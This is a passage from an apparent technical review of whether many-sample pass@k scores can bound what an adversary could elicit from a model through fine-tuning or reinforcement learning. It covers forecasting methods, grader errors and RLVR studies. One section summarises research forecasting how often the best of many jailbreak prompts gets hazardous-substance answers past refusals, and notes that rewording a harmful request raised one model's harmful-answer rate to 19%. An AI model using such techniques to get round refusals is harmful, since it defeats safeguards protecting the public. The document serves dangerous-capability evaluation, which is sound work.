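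A forecast for large k therefore depends mostly on the hardest tasks, which a small sample measures worst. After 100 failures, a task with a success rate of 1% looks much like one with a rate of one in a million. Schaeffer and colleagues fitted a smooth distribution of success rates to the whole set of tasks, using the number of unsolved tasks to determine how much of the distribution lies at its lower end. On synthetic data, this approach estimated the power law's exponent with about a tenth of the relative error of the usual method, which fits a straight line on logarithmic axes.

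*Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan et al., 2025) found that this approach consistently underestimated pass@k at large k. The straight-line method did worse and sometimes predicted pass rates above 100%. It also treats the points on a pass@k curve as independent measurements, although they all come from the same samples.

Kazdan and colleagues' replacement method assumes that success rates follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, and fits it directly to the counts of successes and attempts. It also makes each new attempt on the problem with the fewest successes so far. They tested it on sets of 100 to 200 problems with 10,000 recorded attempts each. Given 10,000 attempts in total, its forecasts up to pass@1000 were more accurate than those of either earlier method. In a synthetic test with 64 problems and only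 256 attempts, its typical error at pass@1000 was about 0.2 percentage points, compared with 17 for the older distribution-fitting method with attempts spread evenly. However, the success rates in that test were uniform, which is a special case of the beta distribution, so the method's assumption was sure to hold. They also could not check success rates below one in 10,000.

Even with better curve fitting and an unlimited number of tasks, n attempts per task do not in general determine average pass@k for k above n, as Singh and Singh (2026) prove in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*. They construct two sets of tasks that would give identical results at 64 attempts each. As k increases, the average probability that all k attempts fail falls as 1/(k + 1) on one set and eventually exponentially on the other.

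They then used Brown and colleagues' data to work out how much this matters for real models. The table gives the share of tasks that would remain unsolved after 1,000 attempts. The ranges contain every value consistent with the results at 16 or 64 attempts per task, ignoring noise from the limited number of tasks. GSM8K is a set of grade-school math problems.

| Model and tasks | Range from 16 attempts | Range from 64 attempts | From 10,000 attempts |
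|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, MATH | 0.09% to 16.8% | 6.6% to 6.8% | 6.7% |
| Llama 3 70B, MATH | 0.003% to 7.6% | 3.1% to 3.2% | 3.1% |
| Llama 3 70B, GSM8K | 0.21% to 0.48% | 0.21% | 0.21% |
| Llama 3 70B, CodeContests | 50% to 78% | 71% | 71% |

Going from 16 to 64 attempts helped greatly here, but Singh and Singh show that no simple summary of task difficulty predicts when it will help this much. Real evaluations also have a limited number of tasks. With 16 attempts on each of 100 to 150 tasks, a deliberately conservative interval, computed without assumptions about the distribution, could not rule out a pass@1000 of nearly 100% in any of the four cases.

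The beta method, fitted to the results at 64 attempts, understated pass@1000 by one to four percentage points in three of the four cases. These errors are small, but an estimate used as a ceiling should not be too low. In the fourth case, GSM8K, the method understated the remaining failures by a factor of at least 85, so it overstated pass@1000. Any forecast beyond the number of attempts made depends on an assumption about the tasks the model has not yet solved. This includes OpenAI's fitted curve for hacking challenges and the research group Epoch AI's cap for the FrontierMath problems.

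### Forecasting the most successful prompts

An adversary can also vary the prompt. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use a small sample of prompts to estimate how successful the best of a much larger number would be. They measure the probability that each prompt in the sample produces the unwanted output. Let Q(n) be the value that this probability exceeds for only one prompt in n. Using extreme-value theory, the statistics of maxima, they assume that ln(1/Q(n)) falls as a power of n, and they estimate the exponent from the ten most successful prompts in the sample.

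For example, suppose the best prompt in 100 succeeds once in a million tries and the best in 1,000 succeeds once in 10,000. The negative natural logarithm of the success rate has fallen by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If it falls by another third each time the number of prompts grows tenfold, the best prompt in 10,000 will succeed about 0.2% of the time and the best in 100,000 about 1.7%.

Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for hazardous information about 19 substances, forecasting from samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to sets of 10,000 to 90,000. Their forecasts for the best prompt were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 orders of magnitude for a log-normal curve fitted to the whole sample. Their forecasts came within a factor of ten 72% of the time. They were too low in 34% of cases, while the log-normal forecasts were too low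 in 72%.

Most of these tests used the probability of one fixed target answer, which can be calculated without sampling. In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 answers per prompt and checked them for a keyword. The average error in that test was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 1.5.

These forecasts are for a model trained to refuse, so they mostly measure how often a prompt gets past the refusal. They would help an evaluator who had tried 1,000 prompts estimate what 50,000 from the same source might achieve. Jones and colleagues did not test adversaries who adapt their prompts to the model's responses. The method is also of little use for a task that the model fails with every prompt, because it needs measurable probabilities to extrapolate from.

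An evaluator can also measure a rare event by altering a copy of the model so that the event happens more often, sampling from the copy, and weighting each sample to correct for the alteration. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) estimated rates of harmful answers near one in 10,000 from 500 samples, 10 to 20 times fewer than ordinary sampling needs. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) tested events as rare as one in a billion on two small models. On the smaller model, for events rarer than one in ten million, 95% of estimates typically fell within a factor of about 16 of the true value.

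If the altered copy rarely takes some route to success, the samples may miss that route, and the estimate will usually be too low. To use the method for a dangerous ability, the evaluator also needs a copy that succeeds fairly often, and making one is already a form of the elicitation that the estimate was supposed to replace. If the attempt works, the evaluator has learned directly that a modified model can do the task.

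### Errors that make the ceiling too low

Singh and Singh point out that changing the prompt, the maximum answer length or the scoring changes which success rate is being measured. The 3/n bound therefore applies only to the evaluator's setup, and the adversary can choose one in which the model succeeds more often.

Angell and colleagues had another model reword each of 309 harmful requests in 25 ordinary ways. For one request, the most effective rewording raised the rate of harmful answers from Phi-4, an open-weight model, from about one in a million to 19%. The increase probably reflects willingness to answer more than ability, and rewording may matter less for a programming task, but an evaluator who has tried only one prompt can't tell how much it matters. Spreading 1,000 attempts over 20 prompts helps find a good prompt but weakens the limit on each one's success rate, because 50 failures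 on a prompt are still consistent with a rate of about 6%.

The rule of three also assumes independent attempts. At a temperature of zero, a model gives nearly the same answer every time, so a thousand attempts provide little more information than one. If the test environment lacks a program the model needs, all thousand may fail for that reason, and running more will not reveal the problem.

Independent attempts can understate what an adversary would get from the same model. Brown and colleagues gave their models no feedback from the automatic checks on programs and proofs, but expected that such feedback would improve the answers. Someone who copies an error message into the next prompt is no longer making independent attempts. The pass@k formula does not cover that case, and Kazdan and colleagues explicitly exclude it.

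Graders can reject correct answers. If a grader recognises only a fraction s of them, the limit after n recorded failures rises from 3/n to

3 / (n × s)

If a grader rejects half of the correct answers, the upper limit on the success rate doubles, and if it rejects all of them, the failures provide no evidence about that rate. Graders reject correct answers even in well-known test sets. Brown and colleagues ran known correct solutions through the tests for 122 CodeContests problems, and the tests for 35 of the problems rejected some of them. Only one GSM8K problem had all 10,000 of Llama 3 70B's attempts marked wrong, and the answer key for that problem was wrong. When a trial reports no adverse events, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends asking how thoroughly the investigators looked as well as how many patients they studied, and the same advice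 applies here.

### Errors that make the ceiling too high

To find out how many successes were lucky guesses, Brown and colleagues read the reasoning behind 105 Llama 3 8B answers that matched the GSM8K answer key. The reasoning was sound in 96, and three of the other nine came from a problem whose listed answer was wrong. On problems the model solved at most 10% of the time, 11 of 15 answers had sound reasoning, or 11 of 12 without the faulty problem. So most of the rare successes came from sound reasoning, at least on problems whose answers are hard to guess.

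Unreliable grading matters more as the true success rate falls. Suppose a model succeeds once in a million attempts and the grader wrongly passes one failure in 10,000. About 99% of the recorded successes will be false, and 10,000 attempts have a 63% chance of producing at least one false success. Tests that give different results on different runs can cause this. Brown and colleagues found such tests for 11.3% of the problems in SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs. Some occasionally rejected the reference solution, and others passed certain answers only on some runs, so inconsistent tests can make the estimated ceiling too high or too low.

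When successes are rare, an evaluator can read all of them and discard the false ones, but this can only lower the upper bound. Reading a few random failures is unlikely to turn up a correct answer that the grader missed, because correct answers are so rare. A better way to find such errors is to run the grader on correct solutions written in several different ways, as Brown and colleagues did with CodeContests.

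### Tasks that are slow to repeat or hard to grade

Almost all of this evidence comes from tasks that a computer can repeat and grade in minutes, which is not true of laboratory work. If a model guides people through a procedure ten times and they fail every time, the exact upper limit on the success rate is 26%. The 3/n shortcut, which works well above about 30 attempts, gives 30%. After only three failures, the exact limit is 63%. The attempts also may not be independent, since people learn from their mistakes and may share equipment or materials. Learning makes later attempts more likely to succeed, so a limit based on beginners could be too low for an adversary who persists.

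Evaluators can replace the physical work with written answers, but someone still has to grade them. If an expert takes ten minutes per answer, grading 1,000 answers takes about a month of full-time work, and grading three million takes about 250 working years. Another language model can grade much faster, but Angell and colleagues, who used models as judges, warn that such judges make mistakes. When successes are very rare, even a small error rate can produce more wrong grades than there are real successes. A written answer also leaves out what goes wrong in the lab, which may make the ceiling too high, and the skill of the person doing the work, which may make it too low.

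An adversary also needs a way to pick out the correct answers, as the Codex-S results showed. On MATH, increasing the samples from 100 to 10,000 raised Llama 3 8B's coverage from 82.9% to 98.4%, but when Brown and colleagues picked the answer by majority vote or with a scoring model, the success rate improved at most from 40.5% to 41.4%. Supervised fine-tuning would avoid this problem because it needs no grader.

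## Comparing models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics and code

The simplest test of the ceiling is to sample a base model many times on a set of problems, train it with reinforcement learning, and sample it again on the same problems. Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University did this for a wide range of models and tasks, and most later work on the question responds to their findings. DeepSeekMath (2024), the paper that introduced GRPO, had already reported the pattern they found, concluding that training mostly promoted correct answers that were already among the model's likely ones. It compared one instruction-tuned model's results on two mathematics benchmarks before and after reinforcement learning.

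### Where the curves cross

For mathematics, Yue and colleagues used Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and the base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters from Alibaba's open-weight Qwen2.5 family. The trained versions came from SimpleRL-Zoo, an open project that had applied GRPO to these base models without supervised fine-tuning first. The project trained them on problems from GSM8K and MATH and rewarded only a correct final answer. Yue and colleagues compared the two versions of each model on problem sets ranging from GSM8K to the 2024 AIME.

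Both versions received the same prompt, without worked examples, and could write up to 16,384 tokens at a temperature of 0.6. Yue and colleagues drew 128 answers per problem on most sets and 1,024 on AIME and one other contest. They also used top-p sampling, which excludes the least likely tokens at each step, here those that together make up roughly the bottom 5% of the probability. This improves most answers, but an answer that depends on an excluded token can never appear, however many samples the evaluator draws. An adversary who trains without top-p could still sample such an answer and reward it.

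The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them on every problem set as the number of attempts, k, rose into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of undergraduate problems in mathematics and science, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at k = 128. Yue and colleagues also tested Oat-Zero-7B and DAPO-32B, two trained models known for strong AIME results. The trained model started nearly 30% ahead in this test, but the base model still overtook it.

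The results for code were similar. Yue and colleagues tested one of the trained models, Coder-R1, on 279 recent problems from LiveCodeBench and on two older sets. Coder-R1 was trained on 12,000 programming problems. Code is a useful check because a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of unit tests by luck. However, developers had already fine-tuned the starting models for code to follow instructions or to reason, so these comparisons show the effect of further training on a fine-tuned model rather than a base model.

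Yue and colleagues also trained a model themselves to see how its scores changed during training. They trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on 2,000 problems from Omni-MATH, an olympiad-level set, and held out another 821 for testing. The table gives the scores with GRPO, in percent.

| | Base model | 150 steps | 300 steps | 450 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training problems, pass@1 | 9.9 | 26.1 | 33.6 | 42.5 |
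| Training problems, pass@256 | 67.2 | 66.3 | 65.3 | 64.3 |
| Held-out problems, pass@1 | 10.2 | 25.1 | 27.1 | 28.3 |
| Held-out problems, pass@256 | 69.1 | 68.3 | 66.6 | 63.9 |

Between steps 150 and 450, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 fell by two points. On the held-out problems, pass@1 rose by only about three points over the same steps, and pass@256 fell by more than four.

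Several remedies did not remove the crossover. Sampling 32 answers per problem during training instead of 8 raised pass@k slightly at large k, but the base model still did better. A small KL penalty, meant to keep the trained model close to the base model, left pass@1 about the same and made pass@128 much worse. Trained models give less varied answers, so Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's temperature until its output was as varied as the base model's. This helped only a little, which suggests that the loss of variety is only part of the explanation.

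### Checks on individual answers

The base model's lead at large k would mean little if it came from lucky guesses. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model could easily guess one correctly in a thousand attempts. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind the correct answers to the hardest problems each model had solved, those with a success rate below 5%. On GSM8K, the base model used sound reasoning at least once on 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model did on 23 of 25.

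The AIME analysis excluded problems that the base model could occasionally get right without any reasoning, which left 18 of the 30. Among the hardest of these, the base model reached the correct answer on seven. Five of the seven had at least one sound solution, and one was unclear. The trained model reached the correct answer on six and had sound solutions to four. These samples are tiny, but lucky guesses do not seem to have helped the base model more than the trained model.

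The two versions also solved largely the same problems. On AIME, the base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, and the trained model solved 19, all of which were among the 23. In a block of about 50 LiveCodeBench problems, the starting model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including one that the starting model had missed.

Yue and colleagues then asked whether the base model could have written the trained model's answers. They used perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is under a model, averaged over its tokens. On two AIME problems, they took 16 answers from each version and calculated the base model's perplexity on all of them. The trained model's answers fell in the lower part of the range for the base model's own answers, so they were fairly probable under the base model. Yue and colleagues concluded that the trained model's reasoning was already present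 in the base model.

This is weaker evidence than it appears, because an average over tokens can obscure a single decisive step. Suppose the base model gives every token of a 1,000-token answer a probability of 0.9, which makes the perplexity 1.11. If one crucial token has a probability of one in a million instead, the perplexity rises only to 1.13, but the base model would almost never write that answer. Long answers that restate the question also have low perplexity, since repeated text is easy to predict. So the perplexity test shows that the base model predicts the tokens of the trained model's answers well on average, but it doesn't measure how many samples an evaluator would need to get one of those answers.

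### A ceiling with plenty of room

Pass@k can work as a ceiling without a crossover. A crossover involves comparing the two models at the same k, while an evaluator mainly wants to know whether the trained model's pass@1 stays below the base model's pass@k. Yue and colleagues also measure this with their sampling efficiency gap, which is the base model's pass@256 minus the trained model's pass@1.

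On the held-out Omni-MATH problems, the gap was between 41 and 45 points for all six reinforcement learning algorithms. On MATH500, an easier set where the base model's pass@256 was 96.2%, it was still 21 to 23 points. None of the algorithms exceeded the ceiling on either set, but all fell well short of it. On the held-out problems, the ceiling was 69% and the best algorithm reached 28%.

The looseness of the ceiling depends partly on what the adversary trains on. On the training problems, the gap shrank from 41 points after 150 steps to 25 after 450, and pass@1 was still rising. Someone who wants a particular dangerous ability can train on tasks very similar to the target task, so the gap on training problems may be the more relevant one.

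An adversary with a grader can also sample the trained model many times, and the base model's pass@256 then leaves no margin as a bound on their success. Training with Reinforce++, one of the six algorithms, raised pass@256 slightly above the base model's on all three sets of problems. The differences were only about half a point, or five problems out of 821, and could be noise. But even if the two models tie, a limit on the trained model's first attempt does not limit its best of 256.

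If reinforcement learning mostly makes good answers easier to reach, better sampling from the base model should achieve much the same thing. Karan and Du tested this in *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) by sampling from a sharpened version of the base model's distribution, which favours answers to which the model already assigns high probability. According to Bangera and Gupta's *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026), this matched RLVR's performance without any training. The result supports Yue and colleagues' interpretation, and it means that an evaluator who lacks the resources for a training run may still be able to use more careful sampling.

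Bangera and Gupta looked for changes inside OLMo-2-1B, a small open model, during reinforcement learning. They took 13 checkpoints from the training run and planted arithmetic mistakes, such as adding 3 to a number, in the model's solutions to GSM8K problems. They then trained simple classifiers, called probes, to detect the mistakes from the model's internal activity. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the probes scored between 0.80 and 0.84 on this kind of mistake at every checkpoint, with no clear trend. A similar probe distinguished early checkpoints from late ones with a score of 0.93 at the final answer, but did little better than chance at the reasoning steps.

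So this training seems to have changed how the model gives its answers more than how it represents mistakes. Representing mistakes is only one of the many things a model might learn, though, and the first checkpoint had already been through 200 steps of reinforcement learning, so the probes would have missed any earlier change. There was also no crossover, as pass@1 rose from 58.0% to 61.3% between the first and last checkpoints and pass@256 rose from 94.5% to 96.9%. Bangera and Gupta measured pass@256 on 128 problems, so its increase amounts to three problems.

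### How solid the crossover is

Two noisy pass@k curves can cross by chance. Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, notes that separate error bars at each k cannot establish whether a crossover is real, because neighbouring points on a curve come from the same samples. Yang instead computes a single confidence band for the difference between the two curves across all k, and counts a crossover as real only if the trained model is clearly ahead at some k and clearly behind at a larger one.

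Yang applied this test to the four SimpleRL-Zoo models from Yue and colleagues' study, using a new mix of 1,000 problems. All four pairs of curves crossed, at values of k between 25 and 74, but three of the crossings failed the test. The fourth passed narrowly and would have failed after a correction for the number of comparisons. The crossings could still be real, because tests of this size often miss small differences. Yang estimated only a 21% chance of detecting the loss for another pair of models, with 1,000 problems and 256 samples each.

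The limit on answer length mattered as much as chance did. Yang compared DeepScaleR, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained by reinforcement learning, with its starting model on the same 1,000 problems. With a limit of 8,000 tokens, the two models' success-rate curves did not cross. At 16,000 they crossed, but the crossing did not pass the test. At 32,000 it did. The starting model hit the limit on 31% of its answers at 8,000 tokens and on 6% at 32,000, so the tight limit had cut off many answers that would have succeeded.

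For a cleaner comparison, Yang collected 1,060 competition problems that did not overlap with DeepScaleR's training data and allowed 32,000 tokens per answer. Two 1.5-billion-parameter models each led their starting model at small k but trailed it by about two points at k = 128. Two 7-billion-parameter models showed no clear loss, and one of them, AceReason-Nemotron-7B, stayed ahead of its starting model at every k up to 128.

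Yang also used GRPO to train four models from one small base model and sampled up to 4,096 answers on each of 3,000 new problems. All four fell behind the base model at a k of about 200 and were still behind at 4,096. The crossover therefore occurs in some models, but it is usually small, and an evaluator can't assume that a new model will show it.

### New successes behind a falling average

Average pass@256 can drop even if the trained model has learned to solve some new problems, as long as it has lost more problems than it gained. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, counted both the problems gained and the problems lost.

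Yuan and colleagues start from a typical training run, in which the model attempts each problem eight times per round. If one attempt succeeds, the success rate is probably about one in eight, and at that rate pass@256 is already almost exactly 1. More training on the problem can improve pass@1 but can't meaningfully improve pass@256. It can also make the model's answers less varied, which may leave the model unable to solve some other problems. They call this overtraining.

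In one experiment, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model specialised in mathematics, was trained for 20 epochs on about 7,500 MATH problems. Between the fifth and twentieth epochs, average pass@1 on two harder test sets rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Stopping at the fifth epoch would have kept most of the gain in pass@1 and avoided much of the decline in pass@256.

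The count covers 976 problems from three test sets. The base model solved 711 of them at least once in 256 attempts and never solved the other 265. After two passes of training, the model solved 70 of those 265 at least once. After 20 passes, it solved 38 of them but no longer solved 152 of the 711. Overall pass@256 therefore fell from 73% to 61%, and the 38 gains can't be seen from that average.

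It is less clear how much of this is new ability. By the rule of three, a model that fails 256 times could still have a success rate of up to 1.2%, and the base model would also have solved some of the 265 problems in a second batch of 256 attempts. Yuan and colleagues calculate that if a problem's success rate had not changed, a single success would be equally likely to occur before or after training, while five successes would all occur after training with a probability of about 3%. Of the 38 problems, 21 had exactly one success and only three had five or more. Some of the losses are also noise, but the base model had answered 32 of the 152 lost problems correctly at least five times.

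Success on a few problems probably went from very rare to slightly less rare, but nearly all of these problems still had a success rate below 2% after training. That would worry an evaluator much less than a jump from no success to reliable performance, and this experiment contains no clear example of such a jump.

Yuan and colleagues also tried training only on problems where all eight attempts had just failed, and pass@256 rose above the base model's on the harder test sets. Training only on problems with more successes tended to lower pass@256. Ordinary GRPO gives the model nothing to learn from when all eight attempts fail, because it subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward. Their method skips that subtraction, so each failed answer becomes less likely and its lost probability moves to other answers, a few of which may be correct.

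This weakens one argument for the ceiling, namely that reinforcement learning needs at least one success on a problem to learn from it. It does not show that the model learned to solve problems it was previously unable to solve. Eight failures are weak evidence of inability, since a model with a pass@256 of 99% on a problem would still fail eight times in a row 87% of the time. The base model could probably already solve many of the training problems occasionally. The results also come from single training runs of one 7-billion-parameter model.

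### When the average holds and a single task breaks it

In Yue and colleagues' results, the base model's success rate over 256 attempts is a loose upper limit on the trained model's average score, but the limit could still fail badly on particular tasks. Of the 821 held-out problems, the base model left about 254 unsolved after 256 attempts. After 450 steps, the trained model's pass@1 was 28.3%. A model that always solved 232 of the problems and never solved the rest would get the same score, and the averages allow all 232 to be among the 254 that the base model never solved. The overlap on AIME and LiveCodeBench makes this very unlikely, but ruling it out requires task-by-task results.

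One of Yang's examples shows how an average can hide opposite changes on individual problems. The starting model solved each of two AIME problems in 14 of 128 attempts (11%). After reinforcement learning, the model solved one of them in 105 of 128 attempts (82%) and the other in none. Yang split the 128 attempts into halves and found the same difference in both, so the difference was not due to chance. The average pass@1 across the two problems rose from 11% to 41%.

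The first problem also shows that too small a k can set the ceiling too low. With a success rate of 11%, the starting model's pass@8 is about 60%, well below the 82% that the trained model reached on a single attempt. Its pass@16 is 84%, just above the trained model's rate. An evaluator who had set the ceiling at eight samples would have underestimated the trained model on this problem, even if the ceiling held for the whole set.

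An adversary may need a model to succeed at only one task and would choose the one where training helps most, so a useful upper bound has to hold for each task separately.

### Which problems a model loses

The losses also matter to an evaluator because they determine what a test of the trained model will miss. Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, argues that they occur mainly on boundary problems, which the base model solves rarely but often enough that 256 attempts have a fair chance of finding a solution (about 0.2% to 10% of the time).

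Zhou's explanation is that training seldom rewards attempts at such problems. At a success rate of 1%, 92% of groups of eight attempts contain no success. Meanwhile, the model keeps changing as it learns from easier problems. If these changes make the rare correct approach rarer before training has rewarded it, the approach may never turn up again. Liu's theorem describes similar interference between problems that share weights.

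Zhou proposes leaving such problems out of the reward and instead penalising the model for drifting from the base model on them. Zhou reports that this removed most of the losses and raised pass@256 above the base model's, but the numbers need caution. The paper gives an average of 654 lost boundary problems per run but only 201 lost problems of all kinds, which can't both be right if they count the same thing. Its scores for the base model and the first GRPO run are also identical to those Yue and colleagues published. The mechanism is plausible without these figures.

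Zhou's remedy is also hard to reconcile with the experiment by Yuan and colleagues. Zhou does not apply the reward to problems with no successes in eight attempts, while Yuan and colleagues trained only on such problems, yet both report a higher pass@256. The two approaches may work for different reasons, but the cause of the losses is evidently not settled.

Yang's data suggest that low initial success rates do not fully explain which problems the trained model stops solving. Of the problems that the starting model solved only once in 128 or 256 attempts and the trained model could still solve, most became several times easier. The loss at large k came from 2% to 3% of the problems the starting model had solved, on which the trained model's success rate fell to zero. On these problems, the trained model nearly always finished its answer properly but kept reaching the same wrong result, often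 the starting model's most common mistake.

Yang's explanation is that a model can fail in very different ways on two problems with the same success rate. Training can easily favour the correct answer when the wrong answers are scattered, but it may strengthen a mistake when most of the wrong answers are the same. An evaluator who records only successes and failures cannot distinguish these cases, but one who also keeps the wrong answers could identify problems where a common mistake might displace the correct answer during training.

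### Starting from earlier checkpoints

Yue and colleagues used base models that had finished pretraining, whereas *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* studies the effect of reinforcement learning on models that have not. The Harvard team pretrained a one-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens and applied GRPO to checkpoints saved along the way. For a checkpoint pretrained on only 4 billion tokens, reinforcement learning on grade-school math problems raised pass@1 on GSM8K from about 2% to about 18%, and it also raised pass@8 and pass@32 substantially.

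The order of training affected the results. When the Harvard team fine-tuned a checkpoint on worked solutions and then applied reinforcement learning to the same questions, pass@1 rose again but pass@32 fell slightly. They hypothesize that the worked solutions had already shown the model the useful approaches, so reinforcement learning did little more than select among them. This can't fully explain the crossover, since the curves also crossed for Yue and colleagues' mathematics models, which had no supervised stage after pretraining.

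The rise in pass@32 weakens the case for using pass@k as a ceiling on what fine-tuning could elicit, but does not refute it. The trained model solved more problems with 32 samples than the original did, so the original's pass@32 did not limit what an adversary could get with the same number of attempts. The original might have caught up at larger k, which the team did not test. The comparison is also uneven, because the untrained checkpoints saw eight worked examples in their prompt and the trained models saw none. Some runs from the earliest checkpoints failed to improve at all, and the reported results exclude them.

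Even so, pass@k before training predicted the outcome well on both GSM8K and MATH, so an evaluator could use it to rank models by their promise for further training. Adding 10 billion tokens of math-rich material to pretraining made the later gains from reinforcement learning on MATH much larger. Quadrupling the model's size raised its scores before and after reinforcement learning but did not increase the gain.

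### When a release scores below its own base model

A released model whose outputs became less varied during reinforcement learning may have a lower pass@k than its base model. In that case, testing only the released model would understate what someone with access to both models could do.

The effect can be large because pass@k is very sensitive to changes in small probabilities. Yang gives an example in which lowering a problem's success rate from 1% to 0.01% cuts its pass@256 from 92% to 2.5%. Average pass@1 would hardly change, and improvements on other problems could easily offset the drop. Yuan and colleagues found that a basic form of reinforcement learning raised pass@1 on the olympiad problems in OlympiadBench but lowered pass@256 from 78.5% to 68.7%. Someone who had tested only the trained model would have set the ceiling about ten points below what the base model could already do.

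If the base model is public, the remedy is to sample both versions and keep the better result for each task, rather than use only the version with the better average. Of the 976 problems, the base model solved 73% and the fully trained model 61%, but together they solved 77%. Part of that increase comes from making twice as many attempts, which an adversary can also do.

If only the release is public, it matters whether the lost solutions can be recovered. Yang gave a trained model up to the first 4,096 tokens of the base model's correct reasoning, and most of the lost problems stayed unsolved, so prompting alone is an unreliable way to recover them. Supervised fine-tuning on a correct solution, however, works even when the model's chance of writing it is close to zero. A trained release can also be a better starting point than its base model despite a lower pass@k. On a long task where every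 step has to succeed, reliability at the common steps may matter more than occasional success on a rare one.

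## Teaching skills the starting model never shows

The base models in Yue and colleagues' study could already solve most of the problems within 256 attempts, so training had little to add at large k. This made the study more likely to find a ceiling at the base model's many-sample success rate. A harder test of that ceiling is whether reinforcement learning can teach a model to solve tasks that it fails every time, or almost every time, before training.

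*ProRL* (2025), by Mingjie Liu and colleagues, was an early paper to argue that a sufficiently long run of reinforcement learning lets a model solve some problems that its base model misses even with extensive sampling. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), Sun, Cao and colleagues trace this gain to letter puzzles laid out in two dimensions, on which the base model did poorly. They also object that evidence of this kind usually comes from models trained on large, mixed datasets, which makes it hard to tell how a model acquired a new ability or whether its pretraining data included something similar. Several later experiments therefore use invented tasks, so that the experimenters know what the model has been trained on.

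### Combining known functions

For *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025, not the team that studied overtraining) wrote 25 small functions that alter a string of letters, for instance by sorting it or removing its vowels, and gave each a meaningless name such as func_16. In the first stage, Llama 3.1 8B answered questions about single functions with the definitions in view. The team then fine-tuned it on about 116,000 of its correct answers with the definitions removed, so that it had to memorise what each name meant.

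In the second stage, the model saw only the functions' names and received a pass-or-fail reward for the final string. It trained on 50,000 problems, making 16 attempts each time a problem came up. The test problems combined functions held out of this stage. A problem's level is the number of functions nested inside one another. The table compares three versions of the second stage.

| Second stage | Two functions | Three functions |
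|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on single functions | under 25% | near 0% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on the model's own correct two-function answers | 15% | at most 2.6% |
| Reinforcement learning on two-function problems | 64% | 27% |

The model trained by reinforcement learning on two-function problems also reached about 15% on four-function problems, up from 1%. On five-function problems, a model trained on a mix of one- and two-function problems led the starting model by about 4 points at pass@1 and about 25 at pass@1024, so its lead grew with k, the opposite of a crossover. On one- and two-function problems, where the starting model already had a high pass@k, the gap shrank as k grew, as Yue and colleagues would predict.

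So the starting model's pass@1024 was not an upper bound on the success rate of an adversary who samples the trained model 1,024 times. It may still have been an upper bound on the trained model's first-attempt success rate, which training raised by only about four points on the five-function problems.

The errors explain much of the gain. On three-function problems, the starting model ignored the nesting in more than half of its answers. After reinforcement learning on two-function problems, it never ignored the nesting, and its most common mistake was to get a single function wrong. A model that applies each function correctly 90% of the time could in principle solve 0.9^3, or 73%, of three-function problems. A ceiling calculated from the separate steps, as in the earlier long-task example, would have been well above the trained model's success rate here.

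The result is also compatible with the argument that reinforcement learning needs successes, because the model had successes to learn from on two-function problems, and what it learned carried over to longer ones. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) reports a similar pattern in Countdown, a puzzle where the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The trained models solved puzzles with more numbers than they had practised on and used arrangements of operations they had not seen in training, though some arrangements stayed difficult.

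Other experiments found no such effect. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) taught a 1.5-billion-parameter model to do arithmetic with relabelled numbers, then applied reinforcement learning to chains of three to five problems. The reinforcement learning worked well if the supervised examples had included chains of two. A model that had learned only the separate problems did not improve at all, which they acknowledge is in tension with the string experiment.

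The starting point may explain the difference. Lifan Yuan and colleagues let their model practise on pairs, which it could sometimes solve. Krishnamurthy and colleagues began with chains of at least three, where a model that had never chained anything may have had almost no successes to reinforce. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) fits this explanation. It reports that accuracy on four-function string problems was still below 3% after 80 million tokens of reinforcement learning alone. Supervised practice on composed problems brought accuracy to about 40%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to about 50% within half that token budget.

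Some of the disagreement remains. Ma and Anand, in *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*, tested models of up to 32 billion parameters on writing programs from 119 basic operations. Reinforcement learning preserved the depth of composition that supervised fine-tuning had taught but did not increase it, as measured by pass@64. An evaluator can't safely assume either that a model which knows the parts will learn to combine them or that it won't.

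### Partial credit and a sudden jump

The most striking failure of a sampled ceiling comes from DELTA, a set of programming problem families that Sun and colleagues built. One group of families adapts Manufactoria, a 2010 Flash game about factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. Sun and colleagues replaced the game's pictures with a small programming language of their own, which no model could have seen in pretraining. In the HAS family, the program must accept a robot only if its tape contains a given sequence of colours.

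Qwen3-4B-Instruct, an open-weight model with 4 billion parameters, had a pass@128 of 0% on this family. After training on 742 of the problems, with another 100 held out for testing, it reached 100%.

Ordinary GRPO with a pass-or-fail reward made no progress, since every attempt failed. Sun and colleagues then rewarded each program for the share of its tests that it passed. A program that passes six tests out of ten scores higher than one that passes three, so training can reinforce the better one even though both are wrong. But this reward stopped helping after about 100 steps, with fewer than one program in 10,000 passing every test.

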